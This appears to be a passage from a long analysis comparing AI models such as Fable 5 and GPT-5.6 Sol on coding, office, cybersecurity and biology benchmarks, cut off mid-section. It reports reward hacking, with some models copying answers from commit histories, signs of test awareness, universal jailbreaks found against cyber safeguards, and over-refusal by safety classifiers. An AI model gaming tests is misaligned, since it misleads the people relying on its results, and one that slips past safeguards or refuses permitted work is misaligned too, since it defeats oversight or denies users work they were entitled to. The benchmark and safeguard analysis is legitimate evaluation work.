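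OpenAI reported that Sol used less than half as many output tokens as Fable 5 and took less than half the time. Terra used about half the tokens and took about a third of the time. OpenAI put Sol's cost saving at about one-third, again a little less than Artificial Analysis's 40%. Three weeks later, OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) claimed "less than half of the cost" for the same comparison without explaining the change. Artificial Analysis revised the index during July, but the revisions it lists for that month changed how answers are scored, which wouldn't affect the cost.

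The choice of tests matters more to the ranking. In June, Artificial Analysis removed a hard version of SWE-Bench Pro from the index and added DeepSWE. OpenAI's own table has Sol about 15 points behind Fable 5 on the standard SWE-Bench Pro, while Sol is three points ahead on DeepSWE. If Artificial Analysis had kept the hard version instead of adding DeepSWE, and the gap had been similar to that on the standard version, Fable 5 would have led the index by about three points.

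The July scores also came before Artificial Analysis's checks for reward hacking, which it added in August. In reward hacking, an agent passes a test without doing the work, for example by copying a published solution.

### Models and their harnesses

According to the methodology page, each row of the index describes "an agent variant, not a model". The comparison is useful to a programmer choosing between Codex with Sol and Claude Code with Fable 5, but it can't show how much of the difference between them comes from the models.

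The harness can easily account for a 2.8-point gap. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, ran several earlier GPT models on SWE-Bench Pro both in Codex and in Terminus-2, a harness that gives a model little more than a command line. The center's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that every model did better in Codex, by 4% (GPT-5.4) to 25% (GPT-5). Claude Code may help Claude models in the same way, so the two effects could partly cancel out.

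The harness also affects the cost. OpenAI's engineers designed Codex to add new material only at the end of a conversation, so that everything before it can be reused from the cache. Codex also limits each tool's output to 10,000 tokens unless the model requests a different limit. Some of Sol's savings therefore probably come from Codex. According to its coding benchmarks page, Artificial Analysis calculates costs at pay-per-token prices, while many programmers pay for a subscription instead.

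A tester has to run both models in the same harness to separate the effect of the model from that of the harness. Artificial Analysis does this for Terminal-Bench in its Intelligence Index, using Terminus 2. Neither model then gets the advantage or the special features of its own developer's harness.

### AA-Briefcase

Fable 5's clearest win in Artificial Analysis's tests was on AA-Briefcase, which simulates office projects lasting several weeks. Artificial Analysis's *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes 91 private tasks in four projects, written by professionals from companies such as Google and McKinsey. For each task, the agent searches hundreds of sometimes contradictory files, including emails, Slack messages and meeting transcripts, then produces work such as a financial model or a board presentation.

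AI judges check the work against a rubric, a list of requirements that it either meets or fails. They also compare it with another model's work on the same task and decide which has the better analysis and which has the better presentation. Artificial Analysis divides the judging among models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to limit any tendency of a judge to favor models from its own company.

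The paired comparisons produce Elo ratings, as in chess. A model gains points when it wins and loses them when it loses, with larger changes for unexpected results. On the usual scale, a model rated *d* points above its opponent is expected to win 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their comparisons. That is 50% for equal ratings, 64% for a 100-point lead, and about 91% for a 400-point lead.

An Elo rating is relative to the other models in the pool, so it can change when the pool does. On GDPval-AA v2, Fable 5's rating fell from 1,818 in mid-June to about 1,760 in July. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each lost nearly 40 points over the same period, which suggests the whole scale shifted.

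On AA-Briefcase, Fable 5 met 56% of the rubric's requirements and Sol met 42%. Fable 5 also led in analytical quality, by 1,764 to 1,592, which means it should win about 73% of direct comparisons. Sol had the highest presentation rating of any model. Artificial Analysis converts the rubric results into simulated matches, then combines the three measures into one rating. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports combined ratings of 1,574 for Fable 5 and 1,505 for Sol in late July. This gap is much narrower than the one in analytical quality because Sol's presentation rating makes up some of the difference.

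The rubric result probably matters more for most buyers, since an attractive slide deck with the wrong figures can do more harm than a plain one. AA-Briefcase was not part of the Intelligence Index in July, but Artificial Analysis added it in September with a weight of 15%.

Fable 5's work on these projects cost $22.30 per task in late July, about eight times its average on the Intelligence Index. In the June results, Fable 5 met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks, and no model met more than half the requirements on 31 of the 91 tasks.

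## SWE-Bench Pro and other coding tests

Fable 5's largest lead over Sol in coding was on SWE-Bench Pro, where it scored 80% to Sol's 64.6%. OpenAI published those two figures side by side on 9 July, a day after it announced that about 30% of the test's tasks were broken.

The data and evaluation company Scale AI released SWE-Bench Pro in August 2025, according to the blog CodingFleet. The tasks come from the recorded history of real software projects. The model gets a project's code as it stood before a past change, along with a written description of what to build or repair. It edits the code without seeing the tests used for grading. The edited code must pass both new tests for the requested change and older tests that check whether everything else still works. The public version has 731 tasks.

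Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* presents the test as a remedy for several weaknesses of earlier ones. Models had probably seen the answers to many older tasks during training, and test designers had often removed ambiguous issues, which made the remaining work unrealistically tidy. OpenAI agreed at first, and its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, whose answers had leaked into training data.

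### OpenAI's audit

By the summer, the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how the company then checked the tasks. An automated filter first analyzed each task's instructions, tests and some models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. OpenAI reviewed those 286 in two ways.

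In one review, agents built on Codex examined each task several times. They could run the tests and search the surrounding code, which helped them judge whether a programmer could reasonably have worked out a missing detail. A researcher then made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. In the other review, five experienced software engineers judged each task themselves before consulting the automated analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

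OpenAI sorted the faults into four kinds:

- Overly strict tests require details that the description doesn't mention, so they reject many solutions that work.
- Underspecified descriptions leave out a requirement that the hidden tests check and that nobody could reasonably infer.
- Low-coverage tests check too little, so an incomplete solution can pass.
- Misleading descriptions point to the wrong behavior or contradict the tests.

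Faros AI's *OpenAI says 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. We saw it first* reports that the most common fault was a hidden test stricter than the task. OpenAI blamed the way the tasks were collected. In a real project, programmers write tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion, and not to judge every possible solution. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro, advised developers to examine their results on it carefully, and called for experienced programmers to build new tests specifically for AI models.

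The software developer Simon Willison wrote that Fable 5 had "crushed" the GPT-5.6 family on this test, and that the result "may help explain why OpenAI chose to publish this article yesterday". OpenAI did have a motive, but it had audited the older test in much the same way in February, and it would have needed time to have five engineers review each of 286 tasks. It also kept the unfavorable result in its launch table. Scale AI does not seem to have replied publicly to the audit.

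A more important weakness than the date is that the filter may have favored OpenAI's models. It looked for tasks where models' failures seemed unfair, and OpenAI did not name the models. If they were mostly OpenAI's, the audit would tend to pick out tasks that GPT models fail, including some that Claude models pass. The engineers' independent judgments reduce this problem, but they only saw tasks that the filter had already flagged.

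### How Fable 5 could score above 70%

Both models attempted the same faulty tasks, so the faults alone can't explain a 15-point gap. Fable 5 passed about 585 tasks and Sol about 472, a difference of 113. If the two models had passed equal numbers of the 200 tasks that the agent review rejected, Fable 5's lead on the other 531 would be 21 points. The models would be level on those 531 only if Fable 5 had passed 113 more of the rejected tasks than Sol, over half of the 200.

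The audit makes Fable 5's score look odd. If no model could legitimately pass a broken task, the highest legitimate score would be about 70%.

| Count used | Broken tasks | Highest honest score | Broken tasks Fable 5 must have passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent review | 200 | 72.6% | At least 54 |
| OpenAI's overall estimate | About 219 | 70% | At least 73 |
| Engineers | 249 | 65.9% | At least 103 |

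Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their low-coverage tests let weak solutions through. This was the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark according to the agent review and 9.4% according to the engineers. If those tasks are counted as passable, the limit rises to between 75% and 77%, and Fable 5 needs to have passed only 24 to 34 of the 170 or 180 tasks whose tests or descriptions worked against it. A model can pass an overly strict test by happening to choose the same function name as the original programmer. Such luck can explain a score above 70%, but Sol should have been lucky about as often, so it doesn't explain why only Fable 5 scored that high.

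The harness could also explain Fable 5's lead, since each company reported results from its own setup. The Center for AI Safety found little sign that Anthropic's setup inflated its scores. In a bare command-line harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%, higher than the 53.4% Anthropic had reported, and Opus 4.5's score was almost identical to the reported one. The GPT models, by contrast, did better in OpenAI's own harness. If Fable 5 and Sol behave like their predecessors, the harnesses did not cause Fable 5's lead.

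Prior exposure to the solutions would explain more. The original fixes are public, and a model that had memorized one would know the exact names and error messages that a strict test requires. In February, OpenAI found some such contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, but much less than in the older test. No model could reproduce a complete reference fix word for word. OpenAI ran that check more than three months before Fable 5's release.

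An agent can also find a solution during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models had copied answers from the projects' commit histories, which record every past change. Nobody has shown that Fable 5's score depended on either kind of exposure.

Fable 5 may instead be better at guessing what a programmer wanted but didn't write down. Snorkel AI (2026) found it especially strong on open-ended requests for new features, solving 45.0% of tasks to a good standard, against 33.3% for Opus 4.8 and 23.8% for GPT-5.5. Snorkel AI also found that Fable 5 showed more signs of knowing it was being tested, such as mentioning hidden tests. A model that expects hidden tests might try to anticipate what they check. Still, OpenAI's reviewers were supposed to call a description underspecified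 only if the missing requirement could not reasonably be inferred, so ordinary good judgment should not be enough to pass many of those tasks.

### DeepSWE's newly written tasks

DeepSWE, a test from the company Datacurve, removes most of the chances for a model to see a solution before writing its own. Epoch AI describes it as 113 long programming tasks set in 91 active open-source projects. Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so there is no public fix to memorize. The agents have no internet access. For each task, Datacurve wrote a grading program that checks what the finished software does, so a solution doesn't have to resemble the reference solution. Every model works in the same simple harness, mini-SWE-agent, and attempts the full set four times.

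On this test Fable 5's lead disappears. These are the scores in OpenAI's launch table.

| Model | SWE-Bench Pro | DeepSWE v1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.0% | 69.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.2% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.6% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 63.4% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 62.7% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59.4% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.2% | 11.8% |

Opus 4.8 beat Sol by almost five points on SWE-Bench Pro and lost to it by almost 14 on DeepSWE. Something other than general programming skill evidently helps Claude models, or hurts GPT models, on SWE-Bench Pro. The three GPT-5.6 models also scored within two points of each other, just below the 65.9% limit implied by the engineers' count, as one would expect if they passed most of the sound tasks and few of the broken ones.

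These results don't establish that Anthropic's models had seen the answers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also did far better on SWE-Bench Pro, so OpenAI's models are the exception in this table. DeepSWE also differs from SWE-Bench Pro in several ways, including its fairer grading, so a model that is good at guessing unstated details would lose that advantage too. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to read Fable 5's attempts at the broken tasks. If it repeatedly chose arbitrary names that appear nowhere in the description or the code, it had probably seen the fixes. Until someone does this, most of the 15 points should not count as evidence that Fable 5 is the better programmer.

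Sol's three-point lead over Fable 5 on DeepSWE is too small to settle which model is better. *Fable 5 vs GPT-5.6 Sol*, a blog post that quotes Datacurve's leaderboard of 9 July, gives margins of error of three points for Sol and four for Fable 5. Sol was clearly cheaper, averaging $8.39 per task to Fable 5's $21.63. Dividing by the pass rates gives about $11.50 per solved task for Sol and $31 for Fable 5. Sol also used about half as many output tokens (60,000 to 119,000) and took fewer steps (61 to 88).

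*DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) includes Fable 5 in its results dated 14 June, two days after Anthropic withdrew the model. Fable 5's score therefore probably predates the stricter classifier.

### FrontierCode and code that a maintainer would accept

Code can pass every test and still be unwelcome in a project because it is hard to read, changes unrelated files or ignores the project's conventions. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, designed FrontierCode to test for these problems. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes 150 tasks that the maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote for their own code, spending more than 40 hours on each. The task descriptions are about a third as long as SWE-Bench Pro's, and the agent has to infer the rest from the project, as a human contributor would.

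Each task has a list of requirements. Some are blockers, meaning the maintainer would refuse a change that didn't meet them. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted sum of the requirements it meets. Cognition runs every model five times at each effort level and reports the level with the best average.

One task calls for a small helper function that prints warnings, to be used everywhere in the program. Opus 4.8 repeatedly used the helper for only the first line of a long warning and printed the rest directly, which the maintainer had made a blocker. The output is the same, so a test that checks only the output would pass. But if someone later changes where the helper sends its warnings, only the first line will move.

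To keep tests from being too strict, Lu and colleagues use a language model to adapt some of them to each solution's names and wording before running them. They report that their benchmark wrongly accepts solutions 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro does. For version 1.1, Cognition also gives a score of zero to runs in which the agent looked up the solution online, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

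Cognition's posts confirm that Fable 5 ranks above Sol. On 12 August, Cognition (2026) reported that xAI's Grok 4.6 had overtaken Sol and was behind only Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, a newer Anthropic model. Fable 5 was still first in September, 0.4 points ahead of OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra, according to Cognition's *GPT-6 Astra is now available in Devin* (2026).

Sol was also cheaper here. Cognition's *GPT-5.6 models are now available in Devin* (2026) reports that Sol cost nearly half as much as "the next best model", which Cognition did not name, and that Luna cost less per task than any other model tested. As in the Coding Agent Index, the models ran in different harnesses, so part of the difference may come from the software around them.

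### CursorBench and vague requests

Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, builds CursorBench from real sessions in its product. The tasks include finding bugs, planning, reviewing code and making changes across several files. Programmers often type very little, and the test keeps their prompts short. According to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, one task consists of an error report and the word "fix". In another, the user blames the wrong part of the program, and the model has to detect the mistake.

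Fable 5 leads Sol by 3.3 points at max effort in version 3.2. Cursor publishes the score and average cost per task at every effort setting.

| Effort | Fable 5 score | Fable 5 cost | Sol score | Sol cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62.1% | $4.46 | 52.6% | $1.01 |
| Medium | 65.2% | $6.80 | 60.0% | $1.95 |
| High | 66.5% | $8.77 | 63.5% | $2.79 |
| Extra high | 68.4% | $11.73 | 64.5% | $3.88 |
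| Max | 70.5% | $17.32 | 67.2% | $5.69 |

Fable 5 scores higher than Sol at every effort level, by almost ten points at low effort. But the levels don't represent equal amounts of work, and a customer can run Sol at a higher one. Sol at high effort beats Fable 5 at low effort for $1.67 less per task, and Sol at max slightly beats Fable 5 at high for about two-thirds of the price. Fable 5 is worth its higher price only for scores above 67.2%, the highest Sol reaches. At max effort, Fable 5 scores 3.3 points higher than Sol but costs $11.63 more per task, or roughly $350 for each additional success. Cursor warns that small differences may be due to chance, so even this lead is not entirely certain.

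Terra is better value here than on the Intelligence Index, where it was rarely the best buy. At max effort it scored 64.9% for $2.89, while Sol at extra high effort scored slightly less and cost a dollar more.

### Which coding work suits each model

Three models tied on Snorkel AI's Senior SWE-Bench but solved different sets of tasks. The benchmark's main ranking counts a task as solved only if the code works and meets a quality standard, which a panel of one Claude model and one GPT model judges. *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports that Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sol each solved 33 of 95 tasks, or 34.7%. Only 13 tasks were solved by all three, while 55 were solved by at least one. A team may therefore gain more by trying a second model when the first fails than by switching from one to the other.

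Fable 5 was the most reliable of the three. Over three attempts at each task, it had the highest share of tasks solved all three times and the highest share solved at least once. This reliability is useful when nobody will check the work closely. Sol's output tokens cost $0.99 per task, compared with $2.98 for Fable 5, so a customer who can check results automatically could let Sol try each task three times for about the same money.

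Sol does best on long, well-defined tasks with a clear test of success, such as those in DeepSWE. On the harder Terminal-Bench 3.0, a set of command-line tasks, it roughly tied Fable 5, 34.4% to 33.8%, and cost about 40% less. The benchmark's organizers found that Sol took more actions than Fable 5 but used fewer tokens. In DeepSWE's shared harness, however, Fable 5 took more steps than Sol, so the difference may come partly from Codex and Claude Code.

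Fable 5 has the advantage when the request is short or the quality of the code matters, as on CursorBench and FrontierCode. It also did somewhat better when the developers of the web framework Ruby on Rails gave each model 21 tasks three times (Ruby on Rails, 2026). Fable 5 succeeded in 57 of 63 runs (90%) and Sol in 84%, a difference of about four runs. Results from June may overstate how well Fable 5 debugs live systems, because it did much worse at diagnosing faults in Mercor's test once the July classifier was in place.

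## Cybersecurity and biology tests

Tests in cybersecurity and advanced biology don't clearly compare Sol with Fable 5. Fable 5's classifiers redirect most requests in these fields to Claude Opus 4.8, or refuse them if the developer hasn't enabled the retry. The tests therefore usually measure an older model or the safeguards.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied Fable 5 and Mythos 5, omits cybersecurity scores for Fable 5 because classifiers flagged so many of its attempts. On a test called ExploitBench, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on such tasks.

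OpenAI compared Sol with the restricted Mythos models in cybersecurity instead. In biology it left Fable 5 out of a test called GeneBench Pro.

### ExploitBench

An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to make a program do something its owner doesn't want. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets toward building one for a known flaw, from reaching the faulty code to taking control of the program. The 41 flaws all come from V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. A grading program checks 16 milestones for each flaw, so a model earns credit for partial progress. The score is the average share of milestones that the model reached in at least one of several attempts.

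| Model | Score in OpenAI's launch table | Score in Anthropic's system card |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 78% | 78% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 74.2% | 69% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.9% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 47.9% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40% | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.2% | – |

OpenAI tested its models with reduced safeguards, and Anthropic turned its safeguards off. The scores therefore measure the underlying models rather than the products on general sale.

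Mythos 5's lead of 4.5 points is hard to interpret because OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) combines the milestones from five attempts at each flaw, while Anthropic combined three. Extra attempts raise the score considerably. Mythos 5 reached 67% of the milestones in an average attempt and 78% over three. OpenAI's figures for Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 match Anthropic's exactly, so OpenAI seems to have reused them. Sol therefore probably had two more attempts per flaw than Mythos 5, and Mythos 5's lead might well be larger with equal attempts.

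Other differences in setup could matter just as much. GPT-5.5 scored 14 points higher in OpenAI's table than in Anthropic's, about three times the gap between Mythos 5 and Sol. OpenAI let the models keep their reasoning from one step to the next, which may have raised their scores. Anthropic's harness prompted its models to continue when they stopped early, but this added only about 0.3 milestones per attempt for Mythos 5.

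The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, provides a better comparison because it ran both models on the same simulated computer networks. Sol completed a 32-step attack on a small corporate network in seven of ten attempts, and an early version of Mythos 5 did so in six of ten. That difference is too small to rank them. Neither model completed an attack on a similar network with basic defenses added. The institute cautioned that its networks are small and that nobody is defending them.

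The models also look nearly equal on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws from a general description. Anthropic reported 83.8% for Mythos 5. OpenAI, which used the test mainly to check its safeguards, reported 83.6% for Sol with blocking switched off. Sol and Mythos 5 therefore seem about equally good at finding flaws, with Mythos 5 perhaps somewhat better at exploiting them. Sol may be more efficient, since OpenAI's preview post described it as competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while using about a third of the output tokens.

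### How much the fallback costs

Anthropic tested both Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, so the difference between their scores gives a rough idea of what a Fable 5 customer loses when Opus 4.8 takes over.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing working exploits for flaws in Firefox | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| ExploitBench | 78% | 40% |
| CyberGym | 83.8% | 78.1% |
| BioMysteryBench, problems that human experts solved | 83.9% | 80.4% |
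| BioMysteryBench, problems that they did not solve | 46.1% | 40.0% |
| SpatialBench Verified (gene activity in tissue) | 69.2% | 66.6% |
| Organic chemistry | 90.1% | 86.2% |

Substituting Opus 4.8 lowers scores by far the most on writing exploits. The loss is less than six points on reproducing reported flaws and between about three and six on analyzing biology data. On these tests, Opus 4.8 is a good substitute for most scientific work but a very poor one for exploit development, which is roughly what Anthropic wanted.

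Ordinary customers may lose more than the table suggests, because Opus 4.8 also has cyber safeguards. Anthropic directs security professionals to its Cyber Verification Program for fuller access to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 made no progress on cyber tasks in Anthropic's own tests with the fallback switched off.

The classifiers also affect tests that aren't about security, as seen in the Terminal-Bench results. In ProgramBench, a model must rebuild a program from its compiled form and documentation. Anthropic gave no separate ProgramBench score for Fable 5 because the model's cyber classifiers block that kind of work.

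### GeneBench Pro

GeneBench Pro tests models on long analyses in genomics and quantitative biology. Sol scored 28.7%, ahead of Terra (23.3%), Opus 4.8 (16%), GPT-5.5 (12%) and Luna (10.8%). OpenAI said it left out Fable 5 because the model refuses most of the questions.

That describes Fable 5 as a developer gets it by default. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 would answer the questions that Fable 5 doesn't, so a customer there could expect a score of around 16%, perhaps a little higher if Fable 5 answered some itself. The customer would then see Sol lead by nearly 13 points, but most of that lead would be over Anthropic's older model.

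OpenAI published no GeneBench Pro score for Mythos 5, though that score would be the fairer test of ability. In Anthropic's biology tests, Mythos 5 usually beat Opus 4.8 by less than ten points. A similar improvement on GeneBench Pro would leave Mythos 5 behind Sol, but this is only a guess, because the gaps can change considerably with a different set of questions. For example, Sol led GPT-5.5 by 30% to 22% on the earlier GeneBench v1, according to The Decoder, and that lead is half the size of its lead on GeneBench Pro.

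### The companies' risk ratings

Each company has its own scale for dangerous abilities, with two levels in each field.

| Field | Sol, Terra and Luna (OpenAI) | Mythos 5 (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | High, below Critical | Tier 1, below Tier 2 |
| Biology and chemistry | High, below Critical | CB-1, below CB-2 |

OpenAI's "High" and Anthropic's "Tier 1" are each the lower of two levels, although "High" sounds more alarming. The scales are fairly similar in biology and chemistry, where the lower level concerns helping people with limited expertise produce known weapons and the upper level concerns new weapons. The cybersecurity scales are harder to match. OpenAI rates a model High if it automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, whereas at Anthropic's Tier 1, large operations still depend on people.

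OpenAI kept Sol below Critical in cybersecurity partly because of a test on widely used, well-protected software. Sol worked for days and found promising flaws, but it never built a complete working exploit. In biology, GPT-5.6 models passed OpenAI's thresholds on three of four tests for the High level and on none of three for Critical. OpenAI had never before given a High rating to the smaller models in a family. The High category is wide enough to include both Sol and Luna, though Luna scored less than half as much as Sol on ExploitBench. OpenAI kept the same ratings and safeguards for the updated versions of Sol and Luna it released in August.

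Anthropic was less sure of its biology rating, calling the decision to keep Mythos 5 below CB-2 much less clear than for earlier models. In one exercise, teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three teams of general biologists using Mythos 5 outperformed all three teams that included specialists. But Anthropic found the model weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from serious mistakes, and judged that it could not replace most kinds of world-class expertise.

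### Two designs for safeguards

OpenAI and Anthropic both run a quick automatic check on all traffic and send suspicious cases to a slower model. In Anthropic's cyber safeguards, a probe looks for warning signs in Claude's internal activity. If it finds any, a separate language model checks the exchange, and the two results together determine whether it is blocked.

OpenAI uses more layers of safeguards. It trains GPT-5.6 to refuse prohibited requests, and fast classifiers pick out conversations about security or biology. A reasoning monitor then compares the content with OpenAI's list of threats and blocks anything it classifies as too risky. Only Sol and Terra have classifiers that can pause an answer partway through. Automated systems also look for patterns across an account's conversations, and some cases go to human reviewers.

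OpenAI contrasts its reasoning monitor with systems that block content based on classifier flags alone. Anthropic also uses a language model for the second check, so the two designs differ less than this contrast suggests. OpenAI does have the advantage of being able to update some of its protections without retraining its classifiers.

For customers, the more important difference is how much each company permits. OpenAI lets everyone use GPT-5.6 for debugging, security education and finding flaws in code under human direction. Only verified users can use it to run large-scale automated searches for flaws or develop more complex exploits. Anthropic's cyber classifiers also cover work that could be either defensive or offensive. The company made its biology classifiers broad because it had become less confident that blocking only a narrow set of weapons questions was enough. One reason was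 that its models had predicted the properties of viral shells used in gene therapy better than specialized software, an ability that could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

OpenAI's restrictions have become stricter too. The company reported that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. That figure would rise whether the safeguards stopped more attackers or more innocent users, so it doesn't show how accurate they are. OpenAI acknowledged that the safeguards can hinder harmless work, and had warned during the preview that they would block or delay some legitimate requests. Anthropic had acknowledged the same of Fable 5's safeguards.

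Published accuracy figures cover only parts of OpenAI's system. On deliberately difficult examples, its monitoring caught 94.8% of the risky biology cases and 80.6% of the risky cybersecurity cases. In a separate test without the monitoring, Sol avoided needless refusals on 98.9% of harmless biology prompts, compared with 91.7% for GPT-5.5.

The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* from SecureBio, an outside nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, also found that Sol readily answered harmless questions, responding to 99% of safe prompts. But Sol refused only 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%. OpenAI had its biology filters switched off for this test, so the 66% probably reflects Sol's training alone, while the best models had the help of filters.

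The UK AI Security Institute also tried to bypass both companies' safeguards. It found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing on OpenAI's cyber safeguards, and OpenAI worked to fix the specific ones reported before launch. Against Fable 5, it had partial success in a short testing period. These results don't establish that Anthropic's safeguards are stronger, because the institute had unusually detailed access to OpenAI's system and warned against comparing its Fable 5 results with those for other models.

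### What a customer can get

Mythos 5 ranks slightly ahead of Sol on ExploitBench, but most customers can't buy Mythos 5 or get the version of Sol that OpenAI tested. Access depends on who the customer is.

| Customer | From OpenAI | From Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user of the companies' apps | Sol, with riskier work blocked | Opus 4.8 for most requests in these fields |
| Developer without the automatic retry | Sol, with riskier work blocked | Refusals for most requests in these fields |
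| Vetted security organization | Sol with fewer restrictions | Mythos 5 |

On the available evidence, Sol is the better choice for an ordinary user with a genomics problem, because the alternative is usually Opus 4.8. Sol is probably also better for reviewing and repairing code, since OpenAI permits that work and Anthropic's classifiers may interrupt it.

No public product is clearly the best at exploit development. OpenAI's safeguards would block at least some of the work in ExploitBench, so Sol would probably score below 73.5% for an unverified customer, possibly far below. Opus 4.8's score of 40% is also too high an estimate for such a customer, because Anthropic measured it with the safeguards off.

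Vetted security teams can choose between two models of similar ability, but OpenAI's program is open to more people. Individuals can apply to it by verifying their identity, while Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to organizations. From September, individuals in OpenAI's program also need a hardware-backed passkey to keep their access. For biology, Anthropic planned to give a small number of researchers Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cyber safeguards. OpenAI offers vetted life-science organizations wider access to GPT-5.6 for biology, but still monitors them and blocks the most dangerous requests.

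Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5, a newer model released in late July, the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that they allow some work on vulnerabilities in source code. Opus 5 is better than Opus 4.8 at cyber tasks but well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting the flaws it finds.

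## JuliaHub's test: design, scores and cost

JuliaHub, an engineering software company, ran Fable 5 and all three GPT-5.6 models in the same harness on five physical modeling problems. Sharing a harness avoids a weakness of several coding comparisons, which ran each model in its own developer's software. Physical modeling is also mostly outside the fields that Fable 5's classifiers screen.

Fable 5 scored highest in JuliaHub's test, and Sol came second at less than a fifth of the cost. The results are in *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Fable 5 for Physical AI, which performs best?*, which JuliaHub's *Physical AI* page dates to 20 July 2026.

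### Dyad and the company that sells it

JuliaHub sells software and services built on Julia, a programming language for scientific computing. MIT News' *How an MIT research project became a global programming language* describes Julia's origins. JuliaHub's main engineering product is Dyad, a language for describing physical systems. An engineer writes the equations that a system obeys, such as Ohm's law for a resistor, and the compiler works out how to solve them, so the engineer doesn't have to write out the steps of the calculation as in most programming languages. JuliaHub's *Dyad 2.0* compares Dyad to Modelica and Simulink, two older tools for the same work.

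The compiler checks the equations before anything runs. It can detect mismatched units, such as a force added to a speed, or a system with more unknowns than equations. But it can't detect that an engineer typed in the wrong mass, and a model with that mistake will compile, run and produce a plausible graph. JuliaHub chose all five problems because they allow this kind of error.

The Dyad agent is a harness that connects a language model to the compiler, the documentation and the simulation tools. It is part of a commercial product, Dyad Studio. JuliaHub says Dyad Studio is free for education and personal non-commercial use, but businesses need a commercial license and must ask for a price. JuliaHub (2026) announced $65 million in new funding in April, along with version 3.0 of Dyad.

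JuliaHub argues that it has an incentive to rank the models honestly, because its customers can use either company's models and it gains by recommending the best one. That is a good reason to trust its ranking more than one from OpenAI or Anthropic, but it doesn't apply to JuliaHub's conclusions about the value of harnesses, because JuliaHub sells one.

The harness may also suit Claude models better. The Dyad agent first shipped with only Anthropic's models. JuliaHub's *Dyad 3.1*, from June, made Claude Opus 4.8 the default and added Anthropic's system for adjusting how much the model thinks. The agent gained OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in July, and *Dyad 3.2* promised GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 in a later patch. As late as August, *Agent Assisted Engineering* described the agent as running on Claude. JuliaHub's engineers had therefore spent much longer refining their tools and instructions with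 Claude than with GPT models.

A poor fit between model and harness can lower a score. Collin, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports that LangChain built a harness for Codex and that its score dropped to 59.6% when LangChain ran it with Claude. Nobody has measured whether the Dyad agent has a similar bias, but any such bias probably favors Fable 5.

### One trial from start to finish

Each trial ran in a closed environment containing the problem, the harness and one model. The model could open the problem's files but not the ground truth.

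The agent first read the problem and any supporting documents. It then turned the description, given in words, tables and diagrams, into equations and wrote them into a Dyad file. If the file failed to compile, the agent fixed the errors the compiler returned. Once the file compiled, the agent could simulate the system, check whether the results made physical sense and revise the equations if they didn't. It decided when to submit.

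JuliaHub's *Using Agentic AI to Build Dyad Models* shows the same loop on a simple electrical circuit, where the agent reads the documentation and looks for ready-made components. Its first attempt fails to compile because the user hasn't installed the electrical library, so it writes the components from scratch. It then runs the circuit to check the physics. The tutorial ends by telling users to verify the agent's work themselves.

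After the agent submitted its model, a grading program simulated both that model and the reference, then compared their trajectories, which record how quantities such as an aircraft's altitude change over time. Comparing trajectories is fairer than comparing code because two engineers can write the same physics in different ways. It also catches models that run without errors but give the wrong answer.

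A program can compare trajectories only if it can find them. JuliaHub's *How the Dyad Agent Builds a Validated HL-20 Model* explains that, in an easier exercise, the company fixed the connection names and subsystem structure in advance so that its software could grade every attempt the same way. JuliaHub probably did something similar in the July study.

Problems 1 to 4 seem to have been graded pass or fail. Every average on them is either 1 or two-thirds, which fits three trials each scored 1 or 0, with at most one failure. The standard was strict, since Terra's only failure differed from the reference by just 1.34%. Solutions to Problem 5 could earn partial credit across eight flight tests.

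### What JuliaHub held fixed

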